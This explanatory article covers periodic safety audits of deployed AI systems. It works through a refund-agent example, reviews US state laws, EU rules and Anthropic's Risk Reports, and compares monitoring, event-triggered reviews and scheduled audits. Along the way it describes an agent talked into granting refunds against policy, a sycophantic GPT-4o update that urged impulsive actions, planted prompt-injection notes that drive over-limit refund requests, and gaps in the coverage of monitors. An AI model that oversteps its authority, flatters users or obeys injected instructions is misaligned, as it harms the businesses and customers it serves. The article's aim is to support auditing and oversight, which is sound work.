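# Periodic safety audits of deployed AI systems: how they work, how often to hold them, and what they catch

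## What a periodic safety audit is, and why deployed systems need re-examination

A periodic safety audit, also called a scheduled audit, is an in-depth re-examination of an AI system that people already use. The organisation responsible for the system schedules the audit in advance, typically every quarter, half-year or year, and holds it whether or not anyone suspects a problem. The audit is part of an assurance programme, which covers all the activities by which an organisation gathers evidence that a system is acceptably safe and keeps that evidence current. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, point out that AI systems face less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products, company accounts or food supply chains.

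Suppose an online shop uses an AI agent for customer service. An agent is a language model that can act through software tools as well as write replies. This one can look up orders, read the refund policy and issue refunds. It may refund up to $100 without approval, but a staff member must approve anything larger.

Such agents do go wrong. DigitalToday, citing a CNBC report, says an IBM executive described a customer-service agent that approved refunds against company policy without any technical defect. Amla (2026), an executive at the IT services company Kyndryl, tells what appears to be the same story in more detail. A customer persuaded the agent to give a refund and then left a glowing public review. Nobody had hacked the agent, and it was working as designed. Both accounts come from companies that sell AI services, so they illustrate the problem better than they show how often it happens.

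The shop has three ways of catching a problem like that. One is continuous monitoring, in which automated checks on live traffic, logs and configuration raise an alert when a preset condition is met. The shop might set an alert for refunds above $5,000 in a day. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US standards agency NIST, uses "monitoring" more broadly to mean any measurement after deployment, which would include scheduled audits.

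An event-triggered review is a reassessment prompted by a specific event, such as an incident, a new model version or a wider permission. If the shop plans to raise the agent's refund limit from $100 to $250, reviewers rerun the refund tests at the new limit before it takes effect for customers.

A scheduled audit needs no such occasion. Suppose the shop holds one every March and September. The auditors read a random sample of refund conversations, including many that set off no alert, and compare each one with the written policy. They try to trick the agent with forged notes and invented hardship stories. They check that the payment system blocks a $101 refund even if the agent requests it. They set off the monitor on purpose to see whether anyone receives the alert. They also sit with the staff who approve large refunds to learn whether they read the cases before approving them.

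The audit interval is the time between scheduled audits, here six months. Detection delay is the time from the start of a problem to its discovery. If the agent starts overpaying customers the week after the March audit, and no alert or complaint reveals it, the shop will find out in September at the earliest.

### Benchmarks, pre-release evaluations and certificates

Companies produce several other kinds of safety evidence, and people often call all of it "auditing". Brundage and colleagues use "evaluation" to mean measuring or analysing the properties of a model, a system or the organisation that runs it, such as how often the refund agent pays out without good reason. They use "verification" to mean checking whether a particular claim is true, such as the shop's claim that a person approves every refund above $100. An audit can involve both, and it covers the organisation's records and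 activities as well as its technology.

A benchmark run is much narrower than an audit. Testers give a model a fixed set of tasks and report a score, which is useful for comparing models. But a high score on customer-service questions doesn't show whether the shop's payment system would stop an oversized refund. Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026) add in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* that developers can engineer their products to do well on a known benchmark, a practice they trace to a dispute over computer benchmarks in the 1990s.

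Pre-release evaluation can go much deeper than a benchmark, but it happens before the system has any customers. Rao and colleagues note that testers mostly work in controlled environments, which cannot reproduce the variety of real use, and that the same input can produce different outputs at different times. An auditor who arrives after six months of operation can review the actual refunds from that period.

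Certification is a formal statement that a system or an organisation meets a standard, and an audit often supplies the evidence for it. Certificates differ in what they cover. The international standard ISO/IEC 42001, for instance, sets requirements for an organisation's AI management system, so a shop could hold that certificate even if its AI agent overpaid customers every day.

### The model and the deployed system

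Much of the confusion about what an audit has established comes from mixing up the model and the deployed system. The model is the trained network that turns text into more text. The deployed system is that model together with its prompts, tools, permissions, data, safeguards and setting of use. The shop almost certainly did not build the model, but it chose the $100 limit, wrote the instructions, connected the payment tool and decided who approves exceptions. Each of those choices affects how much harm a bad output can do.

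Faults can arise in the product built around a model rather than in the model itself, as happened at Anthropic in spring 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes to the company's coding tool and related products. On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning the models did before answering. On 26 March, it shipped a change meant to clear old reasoning once from sessions that had been idle for over an hour, but a bug cleared it again on every later turn, so the model had less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices. On 16 April, it added an instruction to keep answers short, which hurt the quality of the code. Anthropic confirmed that its API, which outside developers use to reach its models directly, was unaffected throughout.

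Anthropic's evaluations did not reproduce the problem at first, and the bug of 26 March got past human and automated code review and several layers of testing. The company found the causes through users' complaints and had fixed everything by 20 April. These were failures of quality, not safety. But an instruction about when to refuse a refund sits in the same place as an instruction about length, so a careless edit could damage it in the same way.

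### Why safety evidence ages

An audit's conclusion always depends on conditions, even when nobody writes them down. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026) proposes a method for tracking them and works through an invented example of a refund agent much like the shop's. After the imaginary company adds an independent check on the payment side, testers force 60 attempts at an over-limit refund, and none goes through. With only 60 attempts, the 95% confidence interval for the failure rate still runs up to 6%. The finding also holds only for the build, payment gateway and period that the testers examined. Such assumptions, when stated, are called validity conditions, and a material change is one large enough that the earlier evidence may no longer hold. Nobody has yet tested the method in practice, but the point about conditions does not depend on it.

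Brundage and colleagues think an accurate audit conclusion can become misleading in some respects within days or weeks. This can happen even if the shop never decided to change its agent.

The supplier may also change a model without changing its name. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT, and made it noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the new version validated users' doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions, and that the company began to withdraw it three days later. Willison (2025) noted that ChatGPT's version of GPT-4o had by then gone through five major updates since launch. If an auditor had made "the system uses GPT-4o" a validity condition, the system would still have met it after every update. A shop would have a fairly obvious reason to worry if its refund agent became more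 eager to please.

New tools and permissions often arrive the same way, as features inside a product that the organisation already has. At workshops that NIST's AI centre held in April and May 2025, participants said it was difficult to keep up with vendors' rapid releases and to check each added feature against policy before it went live. If the supplier of the shop's agent adds store credit as an option, tests that covered only card refunds don't show how the agent handles it.

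A model can also turn out to be more capable than its testers found. People learn to prompt it better, or they improve the scaffolding, which is the software around the model that gives it memory, tools or extra attempts at a task. In a small example from the Anthropic episode, the company reversed its March decision on 7 April 2026 and set the default reasoning effort high again. The models had not changed, but they generally gave better answers with more time to reason, so a test of the product in late March would have understated what it could do by mid-April. Such underestimates matter most when an audit concludes that a system cannot do something. Brundage and colleagues warn that a limited audit of a few weeks will miss capabilities that take sophisticated effort to bring out.

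Attackers improve too. One common technique is prompt injection, which hides instructions in text the agent will read, such as a note on a customer's file. In Srivastava's invented example, 3 of 20 planted notes lead the agent to request a refund above its limit. A real test of this kind would measure only the attacks known at the time. As Srivastava observes, people adapt to the defences they meet, so the result holds only for the attack effort and agent version tested. If someone publishes a new attack in June, a test result from March may no longer hold, even if the agent hasn't changed.

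Ordinary users also change their behaviour, partly in response to what the system does. The customer in Amla's story succeeded through persistence, without technical skill, and other customers can learn to do the same. Routine changes in a system's surroundings can also cause failures. DigitalToday describes a beverage maker whose AI system failed to recognise new holiday labels and kept ordering more production, which left the company with hundreds of thousands of surplus units.

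A safety finding can also go out of date because staff practices change. An approval step may work well in the first month, when two people read a handful of cases a day, and become a formality once the queue grows. A reorganisation can leave a monitor with nobody responsible for it. At the 2025 workshops, one participant raised the problem of not knowing which AI systems employees were using, including on personal devices. There is no good dated case of such drift demonstrably undoing an earlier safety finding, perhaps because it leaves so little trace in the logs. A purely technical test is also less likely to detect this drift than the other causes of outdated findings.

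### Who carries out the audit

An internal audit team has the fullest access, but Brundage and colleagues consider it too close to the company to provide credible assurance on its own. An outside firm works under contract and usually sees only part of the system. Brundage and colleagues put the cost of a limited audit for developers of the most advanced models very roughly at $300,000 to $600,000. In an embedded assessment, outside evaluators work within the developer with access like an employee's. A regulator checks whether the organisation meets its legal duties and may examine its documents and logs.

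Brundage and colleagues reserve the term "frontier AI auditing" for audits by independent third parties. Vadlamani and colleagues use "auditor" more loosely and include internal teams, academic researchers and even users who report failures. The looser usage suits a company like the shop, which may never hire an outside firm. Whoever audits the shop can examine its prompts, permissions and refund records, but not the inner workings of a supplier's model. Brundage and colleagues argue that an audit of such a company is fully credible only if someone has audited the underlying model too.

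### What the calendar might add

Scheduled audits are useful mainly for finding important changes that don't trigger a review. Most of the changes described above could trigger one. Instead of scheduling audits, the shop could order a review after every supplier notice, new permission, published attack and serious complaint, and leave the monitor running in between. If this caught every change that mattered, a scheduled audit would mostly repeat work already done.

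Reviews triggered by events may miss problems. Someone has to notice an event before it can start a review, and a slow decline in how carefully staff read refund cases produces no such event. Someone also has to decide that the change is important enough to review. In Srivastava's worked example, a small edit to the prompt leaves all the existing evidence valid, while a major change of model invalidates the result on over-limit refunds. But Anthropic's instruction about length was also a small addition, and it had passed weeks of internal testing. When the company later removed prompt lines one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations, one of them showed a 3% drop. Srivastava also concedes that the method does not model how many small changes, each harmless when judged alone, add up. Brundage and colleagues add that the field has no agreed threshold for how large a change should force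 a new review.

None of this proves that audits on fixed dates are the remedy. Evidence about a system can become outdated in weeks, and in the Anthropic case user complaints exposed the faults well before a half-yearly audit would have taken place. Brundage and colleagues would keep periodic deep assessments, perhaps annual or semiannual, mainly for slow-moving matters such as governance and safety culture, and use event-triggered reviews for releases and incidents. Rao and colleagues list the best frequency for monitoring among the field's open questions. It is still unclear how many problems scheduled audits find that event-triggered reviews would have missed, and whether they find them soon enough to justify the cost.

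## Who requires periodic reassessment, and how often

The shop with the refund agent chose its own audit dates, and none of the rules described here would require it to re-examine the agent every six months. The laws and policies that set fixed dates mostly apply to developers of the most capable models and to very large online platforms. On those dates, the companies often have to submit reports they write about themselves. Independent audits are rarer, and laws that require them usually set a yearly interval.

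### State laws in the United States

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, places its heavier duties on "large frontier developers". These are companies that have trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations and that, with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. AGORA, an online archive of AI laws and policies, reproduces the text in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). Every three months, such a company must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its models within the company, which may begin long before customers get them. A catastrophic risk is the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in damage, in one of a few listed ways, such as helping someone make a biological weapon.

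This duty is limited. The company makes the assessment and writes the summary itself. The law doesn't specify how thorough the assessment must be, and the company may replace the three-month schedule with "another reasonable schedule" if it informs the office in writing. The summaries are confidential and exempt from the state's public records law.

They also leave out the models that the public uses. For those, SB 53 requires a transparency report when a developer releases a new model or a substantially modified version of an old one. The developer explains in its published safety framework how it decides what counts as substantial, and it must review that framework once a year. But an unmodified model could stay on the market for years without SB 53 itself requiring anyone to test it again.

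New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), from the law firm Wiley. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the first version in December 2025 and a heavily amended one on 27 March 2026. The amended act closely tracks California's in many respects, according to *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), from the law firm Cooley. The legislature's declared intent is "to create more transparency" (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*). Neither state requires an outside audit.

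Illinois will require large frontier developers to undergo an annual audit by an independent third party under SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026. The requirement starts on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later. The act also requires nearly the same quarterly summary as California's law. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes the audit requirement as the first of its kind, with no equivalent in California or New York.

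Under the act, neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result. The auditor must have experience employing or contracting people who understand the safety of frontier models. The developer must hand over all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it has published, but it may require the auditor to read them on its premises and may restrict note-taking. The auditor then reports whether the developer has "substantially complied", describes any material deviations and assesses the developer's internal controls. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

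The Illinois act requires an audit of a developer's compliance with the act's own section on frameworks and reports. This is narrower than news coverage made it sound. Washington Examiner's *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models* described "independent inspections of AI systems". For example, a developer's framework might promise new biological-weapons tests after every substantial modification, and in May the developer might give a model new tools but class the change as minor. The auditor can check whether that classification followed the framework's criteria, but a developer that faithfully applies undemanding criteria should pass. The audit provisions don't require the auditor to run the tests, and they don't mention access to the model.

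That is still an improvement on a summary that nobody outside checks. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes it as a move from self-reported compliance to independent verification. It fits Brundage and colleagues' definition of verification, because the auditor checks whether claims are true. The value of that check will depend on how much developers promise in their frameworks.

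Congress could still change these requirements. eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance* (2026) describes a bipartisan House discussion draft, released on 4 June 2026, that would create a federal framework and temporarily limit some state regulation. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* considered federal legislation unlikely in the near term and argued that the three state laws had in effect become a national standard. The Illinois act lets developers comply with a designated federal rule instead, but only if that rule requires independent audits at least roughly equivalent to its own.

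### European rules

Article 72 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to collect and analyse data on the systems' performance throughout their life, under a written plan. It sets no audit interval, so this is closer to continuous monitoring than to a scheduled audit. The EU has moved to postpone the high-risk duties, which were originally due in August 2026. A refund agent would probably not count as high-risk.

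The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice sets out the details for the most capable general-purpose models. Developers can sign it to show that they meet the act's requirements. Signatories give the EU's AI Office a report on each model's safety and update it when they have reason to think the original justification no longer holds. A serious incident, new tools or a change in how people use the model could be such a reason. Signatories also update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months. They may skip this update if the model has not changed, or if a more capable one will replace it within a month.

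That exemption contradicts the purpose of a scheduled audit, because the risk from an unchanged model can still change as attackers and users do. The event triggers in the code partly make up for this, but only if the developer notices the event.

The Digital Services Act has the firmest annual audit requirement of the three European instruments. Online platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must pay for an independent audit at least once a year and publish the results. They must also assess their own systemic risks every year, and again before launching any feature likely to have a critical effect on those risks. The act covers AI only where it is part of such a service, for instance in choosing which posts people see. But together these requirements are more complete than any yet in force for frontier models in the American states.

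### Why Anthropic moved from thresholds to regular reports

Anthropic has changed its assessment schedule more than once. Its voluntary policy for managing catastrophic risks, first published in September 2023, called for evaluations every three months. In October 2024 the company admitted that it had completed the latest round three days late. Anthropic (2026) explains on its policy page that the delay had allowed better "elicitation", the work of bringing out everything a model can do, and that it was extending the interval to six months to avoid rushing that work.

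The change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) adds that the quarterly schedule had forced teams to prioritize frequent evaluations over more comprehensive ones and better methods. The complaint is believable, because a team that spends most of each quarter running tests has little time left to improve them, though a company that has just missed a deadline also has an interest in a longer one. The 2024 rule also required a full assessment after six months of accumulated improvements to a trained model, or when "effective compute", which combines computing power with the efficiency of its use, had grown fourfold.

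The company used those assessments to apply a set of if-then commitments. If a model crossed a capability threshold, such as being able to help novices make biological weapons, the company had to have stricter safeguards in place. In February 2026, with version 3.0 of the policy, the company largely dropped this structure as a binding plan for itself. The capability thresholds remain, but they are now attached to recommendations for the whole industry. The company's own assessments appear in regular Risk Reports.

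One reason was that nobody could tell reliably when a model had crossed a threshold. Anthropic (2026) writes that its models had come to pass most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing was not strong evidence that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. An event can only trigger a review if people can agree that it has happened, as they can with the trigger for re-testing the shop's agent, a rise in the refund limit from $100 to $250.

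The other reason was pressure on the people making the judgement. Under Anthropic's old policy, finding that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds would have required the company to pause or slow development unilaterally. Holden Karnofsky, who led the policy's rewrite, says in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that he felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that the models lacked the capabilities in question, though he does not think the company made unreasonable calls. He expects a regular report to be easier to write honestly, because it only has to describe the risk, and no particular conclusion sets off a drastic consequence.

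Karnofsky also suggests that regular reports can restrain a company between publication dates. He says that after Anthropic published an account of its safeguards in May 2025, staff considering a change to them would often point out that they would have to explain it in the next update. This benefit of a regular schedule is plausible but modest, and Karnofsky has a stake in the new design. He concedes that nothing in the policy forces the reports to be good.

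### What the Risk Reports cover, and who checks them

Version 3.4 of the policy, in effect since 8 July 2026, commits Anthropic to a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers all the company's publicly deployed models, plus any internal models that it judges to pose significantly greater risks of certain kinds than those in earlier reports. It describes the threats considered, the test results and the safeguards, and explains whether the benefits justify the remaining risk. The company must also account for noteworthy changes to its safeguards since the previous report and reconsider decisions it has made since then to deploy models internally. Anthropic published the first report, which is more than 100 pages long, in February 2026.

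A report describes the company as of a "coverage date" up to 30 days before publication. Anthropic added this allowance in July so that authors could be thorough without having to include last-minute developments. If Anthropic waits the full six months between reports, the information in the latest one could be about seven months old when the next one appears.

Anthropic must do an extra analysis between regular reports in two cases. The first is when it publicly releases a model that it judges significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already analysed publicly. The second is when it finds that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks of high-stakes misalignment, or of automating research, than any model it has publicly analysed. That analysis is due within 30 days. These additions address a complaint in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a commentary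 on the forum LessWrong, that a cycle of three to six months does not correspond to model releases. The commentary's author found the arrangement much more sensible after realising that the reports came on top of the analyses published with new models. Anthropic still decides what counts as "significantly" more capable, and several small improvements might each be too minor to require an extra analysis.

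Anthropic also mostly assesses itself. Its experts draft the report, colleagues criticise it, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of implementing the policy, approve it. The report then goes to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company. Their approval is required only if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that competitors' models pose similar risks anyway.

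Anthropic must obtain an outside review of a report only if the report covers a "highly capable" model and is so heavily redacted that a reader of the public version could not meaningfully judge its conclusions. A highly capable model is roughly one that could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or that has helped to double the pace of AI progress. Since April 2026, the trust has been able to request a review in other cases. Reviewers receive a nearly complete copy of the report within a week of its going to the board and are free to publish criticism. They have 30 days to comment, so their views may arrive after the chief executive has made the decision. Anthropic hopes to move the review earlier.

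The company separately commits to having a third party check, about once a year, whether it followed the policy's main procedures. Under the policy, this review covers procedure and not "substantive outcomes". As in the Illinois audit, outsiders check whether the company did what it promised, while the company's own staff judge how dangerous its models are.

Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, assess the change on the blog of GovAI, an AI governance research organisation. Their first reaction was rather negative but improved on closer reading. They praise the Risk Reports for covering internal models, which can be dangerous before any customer sees them, and for explaining the reasoning behind decisions to proceed. They write that no other frontier company does this in a structured way. They think being honest about constraints is better than retaining a promise to pause that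 Anthropic would probably not have honoured.

Williams and Freund mainly criticise the reports because Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. Anthropic says no well-established organisations exist to do outside reviews. Williams and Freund reply that it could help to create them, for instance by showing demand through a commitment to work with them. They also point out that a report which finds the risk unacceptable, but justifies deployment anyway, will not cause the alarm that a pause would have. Karnofsky's remedy of removing the consequences of a bad finding makes it easier to write down but also easier to ignore. The trust gained the power to request reviews after their article, which meets part of the criticism, but the automatic trigger remains as narrow as before.

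### Other developers

OpenAI has relied more on events to prompt reassessment. Its April 2025 Preparedness Framework called for an assessment when the company planned to release a new frontier model or changed the conditions of use so much that earlier findings no longer applied, but set no calendar interval. In November 2026, OpenAI added a review before each new stage of a model's use, from research to use by staff to public release. That rule would not require another review of a model that stayed at one stage for a year. Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, in May 2024, combined events and time intervals. The company aimed to evaluate its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of progress in fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model.

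Anthropic and OpenAI also pledged in 2026 to host embedded evaluators, who could see far more than a reviewer who receives a finished report. But hosting evaluators does not determine how often they will re-examine a deployed system, and the interval matters as much for them as for any other auditor.

### Internal auditors and banks

A company like the shop is more likely to face periodic review from its internal auditors than under any of these laws and policies. The Institute of Internal Auditors, the profession's international body, requires the head of an audit department to base the audit plan on a risk assessment made at least once a year. Many departments also revisit the plan each quarter. The plan sets which parts of the business to examine next, so auditors can review it every quarter without examining the refund agent this year or next.

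American banks used to have a firmer rule. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and another bank regulator told banks, in guidance known as SR 11-7, to review every model at least annually, and more often if warranted, to see whether it was working as intended. The regulators had in mind models for tasks such as credit scoring. In April 2026 regulators replaced SR 11-7 with new guidance that leaves generative and agentic AI out of scope, so a bank that runs a refund agent like the shop's has to choose its own review interval.

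### What "quarterly" means in practice

Quarterly work under these rules and policies is usually paperwork. In California and Illinois it is a confidential summary, and in an internal audit department it is another review of the plan. Anthropic's board receives quarterly updates on staff reports of possible breaches of the policy. Anthropic's Risk Reports are much more substantial, but the company writes them itself and may take six months over each. Outside auditors come about once a year, mostly to check compliance. None of the instruments in the table below guarantees that outsiders will test a frontier model at a fixed interval.

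| Instrument | Interval | Event triggers | Who does the work | What they examine | Who sees the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, internal-use summaries | Three months, or another reasonable schedule | None for the summaries; separate reports on new or substantially modified models and on serious incidents | The developer | Catastrophic risk from the developer's own use of its models | A state office, in confidence |
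| Illinois act, audit (from 2028) | One year | None for the audit; separate reports on new or substantially modified models and on serious incidents | An independent third party | Compliance with the act's rules on frameworks and reports; internal controls | State officials and the public, with redactions |
| EU AI Act, Article 72 | None fixed; lifelong monitoring | Set by the provider's monitoring plan | The provider of a high-risk system | Performance and continued compliance | Mainly the provider; authorities can ask for the records |
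| EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice | Six months for a signatory's most capable models, with exemptions | Changes or incidents that undermine the earlier safety justification | The developer, sometimes with outside evaluators | Systemic risks of the model and their mitigation | The EU's AI Office |
| EU Digital Services Act, audit | One year at most | None for the audit; a separate risk assessment before critical new features | An independent auditor | The platform's compliance with its duties | Regulators and the public, with redactions |
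| Anthropic, Risk Reports | Three to six months | A significantly more capable public model, or a significantly riskier internal one | Company staff; outside reviewers in narrow cases | Capabilities, safeguards and overall catastrophic risk | The board, the trust and staff; the public, with redactions |
| Anthropic, procedural review | About one year | None | A third party | Whether the company followed its main procedures | No commitment to publish |
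| Internal audit planning | One year at most, often with a quarterly update | Changes in the organisation's risks | The internal audit department | Which activities to audit | Senior management and the board |

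## What scheduled audits, monitoring and event-triggered reviews can each see

The rules and policies above differ widely in how much they rely on scheduled audits, event-triggered reviews and monitoring throughout a system's life. Whether a mix makes sense depends on which faults each kind of check can find and how soon.

### Continuous monitoring

Monitoring is by far the fastest of the three. The shop's alert for refunds above $5,000 in a day can go off within minutes, at any hour.

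However well a monitor detects failures, its alerts prevent harm only if somebody acts on them in time. Srivastava expresses the chance that monitoring contains a failure as d × t × c, where d is the chance that monitoring detects the failure, t is the chance that someone then intervenes in time, and c is the chance that the intervention contains it. In an invented example, d is between 70% and 90%, and t and c are each between 60% and 80%, so monitoring contains between 25% and 58% of failures.

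*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes how monitoring systems fail at the companies that build the most capable models. Running the strongest monitors on all activity costs too much, so developers often apply cheap monitors broadly and keep the strong ones for riskier work. Some activity may go unmonitored, or the rules that assign activity to monitors may send dangerous activity to a weak one. A monitor can also misclassify the activity it receives, and a later filter can discard a correct warning before anyone reads it. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, found gaps in coverage and accuracy when it tested Anthropic's internal monitors in March 2026.

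A monitor also needs a measurable rule. Vadlamani and colleagues want to turn auditing into continuous statistical monitoring, which would estimate the risk that a system is breaking a rule on fairness or safety. They acknowledge that people often disagree about the rule, and that the correct answers needed to check it may arrive late or never. Their example is COMPAS, a tool that American courts used to predict reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica found racial disparities in its false positives. The developer, using the same data, replied that the tool met a different definition of fairness. The shop can easily count refunds per day, but someone has to define an unfair refusal before it can count those.

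An absence of alerts doesn't show that the safeguards work, either. Srivastava says that monitoring establishes whether a signal has crossed a threshold, and that silence about something nobody monitors is no evidence of safety. If the refund agent hasn't requested more than $100 since March, the logs can't show whether the payment system would still block such a request, so someone has to test it. The monitors need testing too, and *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) warns that automated audit tools risk an "infinite regress" of checks on checks.

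### Event-triggered reviews

Event-triggered reviews use scarce expert time when risk has changed. Each one examines only the evidence that the event puts in doubt and usually leads to a narrow decision, such as whether to go ahead, add a restriction or rerun a test. If the event is planned, like the rise in the refund limit, the review can find a fault before it affects any customer. Reviews vary in speed. Gomez and colleagues give six to eight weeks for a "rapid assurance" review, which offers less certainty than a full audit.

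The Council on Criminal Justice's *Appendix H*, part of an assessment framework for AI in criminal justice, has an unusually concrete list of triggers. A vendor should carry out a full new assessment after any of these events:

- an update that alters the system's core functions, learning process or decision logic
- use for a new purpose or on a new population
- evidence of errors, unexpected behaviour or declining performance
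- signs of bias or a constitutional problem
- a change in the relevant law, policy or human rights environment

The framework also calls for annual reassessment of systems that pose a substantial risk, whether or not anything has triggered a review. A likely reason is that one trigger, evidence of errors or bias, can start a review only after another check or an injured person has brought it to light, and by then the harm may already have happened.

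Charnock and colleagues add that many triggering events are visible only to the developer, so outside evaluators depend on the company to report them promptly and honestly. The two sides may also disagree about whether an event deserves a review. A business that buys access to a model is in much the same position with its supplier.

Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, examined what five model providers and one hosting platform promise in their public documents. None of the contracts guaranteed that a particular model would stay the same or that the provider would announce a change to it. In the two cases where Facchini could compare stated and actual notice periods, OpenAI and Mistral had each stated six months for retiring a model and gave three. In October 2026, Google began redirecting requests for one Gemini model to its successor. It recorded this in a changelog, but nothing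 in the model's responses showed it. Providers may also change the infrastructure or safety filters around an unchanged model without publishing a date.

Facchini concludes that organisations should repeat audits when the model changes, not at a fixed interval, and that providers should have to announce changes and identify the model version in every response. Those duties would make event-triggered reviews much more dependable. But Facchini's own tests also show why scheduled audits are useful. One model showed a significantly different pattern of bias a year later under the same name, and no document recorded a change that would explain it, so it took a repeat test to find the difference.

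### Scheduled audits

A scheduled audit does not need an alert or an announcement to trigger it. Auditors can spend days trying to make the agent do things that no customer has yet attempted, whereas monitoring records only what people have already got the agent to do.

Gomez and colleagues divide audits into three levels. Model-level audits test dangerous capabilities and the reliability of refusals. System-level audits examine access controls, logging, monitoring and incident response. Governance-level audits examine who makes decisions and how warnings reach them. An audit at one level can miss a failure at another. A system-level audit can show whether staff would notice a jailbreak (a prompt that gets around a model's restrictions), but not how often jailbreaks succeed. A governance-level audit can find good procedures on paper while the technical controls fail. They cite the credit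 agency Equifax, which had risk registers and incident policies in 2017 but left known vulnerabilities unpatched until attackers exploited them.

How well human approval works is particularly hard to judge from documents. Srivastava proposes planting requests that staff should reject and counting how many they catch at a realistic workload. Very quick decisions and near-universal approval together suggest that staff are not reading the cases.

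Scheduled audits can miss rare failures, even when they examine each case in depth. If a fault affects a proportion p of cases, and cases are independent, a random sample of n cases has a 1 − (1 − p)^n chance of including at least one faulty case. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), a proposal for checking whether researchers still understand work produced with AI, gives an example in which 25% of cases fail and 17 random checks have a 99% chance of finding a failure. If only 1% of cases fail, 17 checks have about a 16% chance, and a 99% chance requires 459 checks.

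So auditors mostly find rare failures by creating the conditions for them, such as by sending the payment system hundreds of oversized requests. But Srivastava calculates that 299 attempts without a failure show, with 95% confidence, only that the failure rate is below 1%. Showing that it is below 0.1% takes 2,995 such attempts.

One deep audit can also miss faults that a second would find. *Agentic Discovery of Soundness Bugs in Safe Rust Bindings* (2026) reports an experiment in which AI models repeatedly audited the same software for a type of programming defect. Over three audits, one model given the fullest instructions found 25 defects that were not yet public, but only 10 turned up in all three. Auditing code is a much narrower task than auditing a deployed system, so the proportion may be different for deployed systems. The result still suggests that a clean report can partly reflect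 where the auditors happened to look.

The main weakness of scheduled audits is delay. A formal internal audit often takes several weeks and occupies the engineers and safety staff who answer the auditors' questions. Gomez and colleagues describe annual audits as standard for high-risk areas and say that half-yearly or quarterly audits are rarely documented even in high-risk industries. Auditing too often leads to "assurance fatigue". Findings about a model go out of date fastest, because new jailbreaks keep appearing, while findings about governance last longest. People can also prepare for an audit when they know its date in advance.

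### How small changes add up

Scheduled audits are most useful for catching changes that are each too small to trigger a review. Kwon and Casper (2026) make this argument in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* about models that AI companies use internally. No customers depend on a stable version of such a model, so staff can keep training it on company data, connecting it to tools and copying it into new variants.

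In Kwon and Casper's example, a company assesses a system in January. Throughout February, staff fine-tune it daily, add tools and change the workflows around it. By March, its capabilities may be substantially different. But the company sets its own criteria for a material change, so it never has to disclose anything if it judges each step immaterial. They see a similar gap in the EU's code of practice, which leaves the provider to decide whether its safety justification still holds.

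The refund agent could drift in the same way, partly for statistical reasons. Suppose that in March it wrongly pays out in 120 of 600 difficult test cases. The shop makes ten small edits to the prompt, and each one raises the number of errors by 3%. The first edit adds about four errors. Two runs of the same test could easily differ by that much, so a careful reviewer might well approve it. After ten edits the agent makes about 161 errors, an increase that chance alone would rarely produce.

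The comparison with March exposes the problem, and the audit date only ensures that someone makes it. A trigger could do the same if it depended on the number of changes as well as the significance of each one. Srivastava recommends a limit on accumulated small changes, and the shop could follow that advice by rerunning all 600 cases after every fifth edit, however harmless each edit looked. The count would include only edits that the shop records, so it would miss unlogged changes such as a supplier's new infrastructure or staff approving refunds more hastily.

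Kwon and Casper doubt that quarterly checks solve the problem either. They write that for a constantly changing system, these may be "periodic snapshots of moving targets". They are discussing state laws under which companies submit only a summary, so a regulator couldn't compare one quarter's results with the next in any detail. A real audit would at least measure how much the system had changed. But the system could still do harm in the months between audits, and shortening that interval means doing more audits.

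### Matching each check to the speed of change

Brundage and colleagues would assess governance in depth once or twice a year and let releases and incidents trigger reviews. Their general rule is to time each check according to how quickly its subject changes. Configuration, API behaviour and patterns of use can change at any time, so they need automated monitoring. The timing would also depend on the seriousness of the risk and the amount of uncertainty.

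A lead auditor would combine the results. Each certificate would list the conditions under which it is valid and would lapse automatically if any of them stopped holding. For the shop, this might mean logging every change to the agent's settings, testing each new model before use and examining the approval team every six months.

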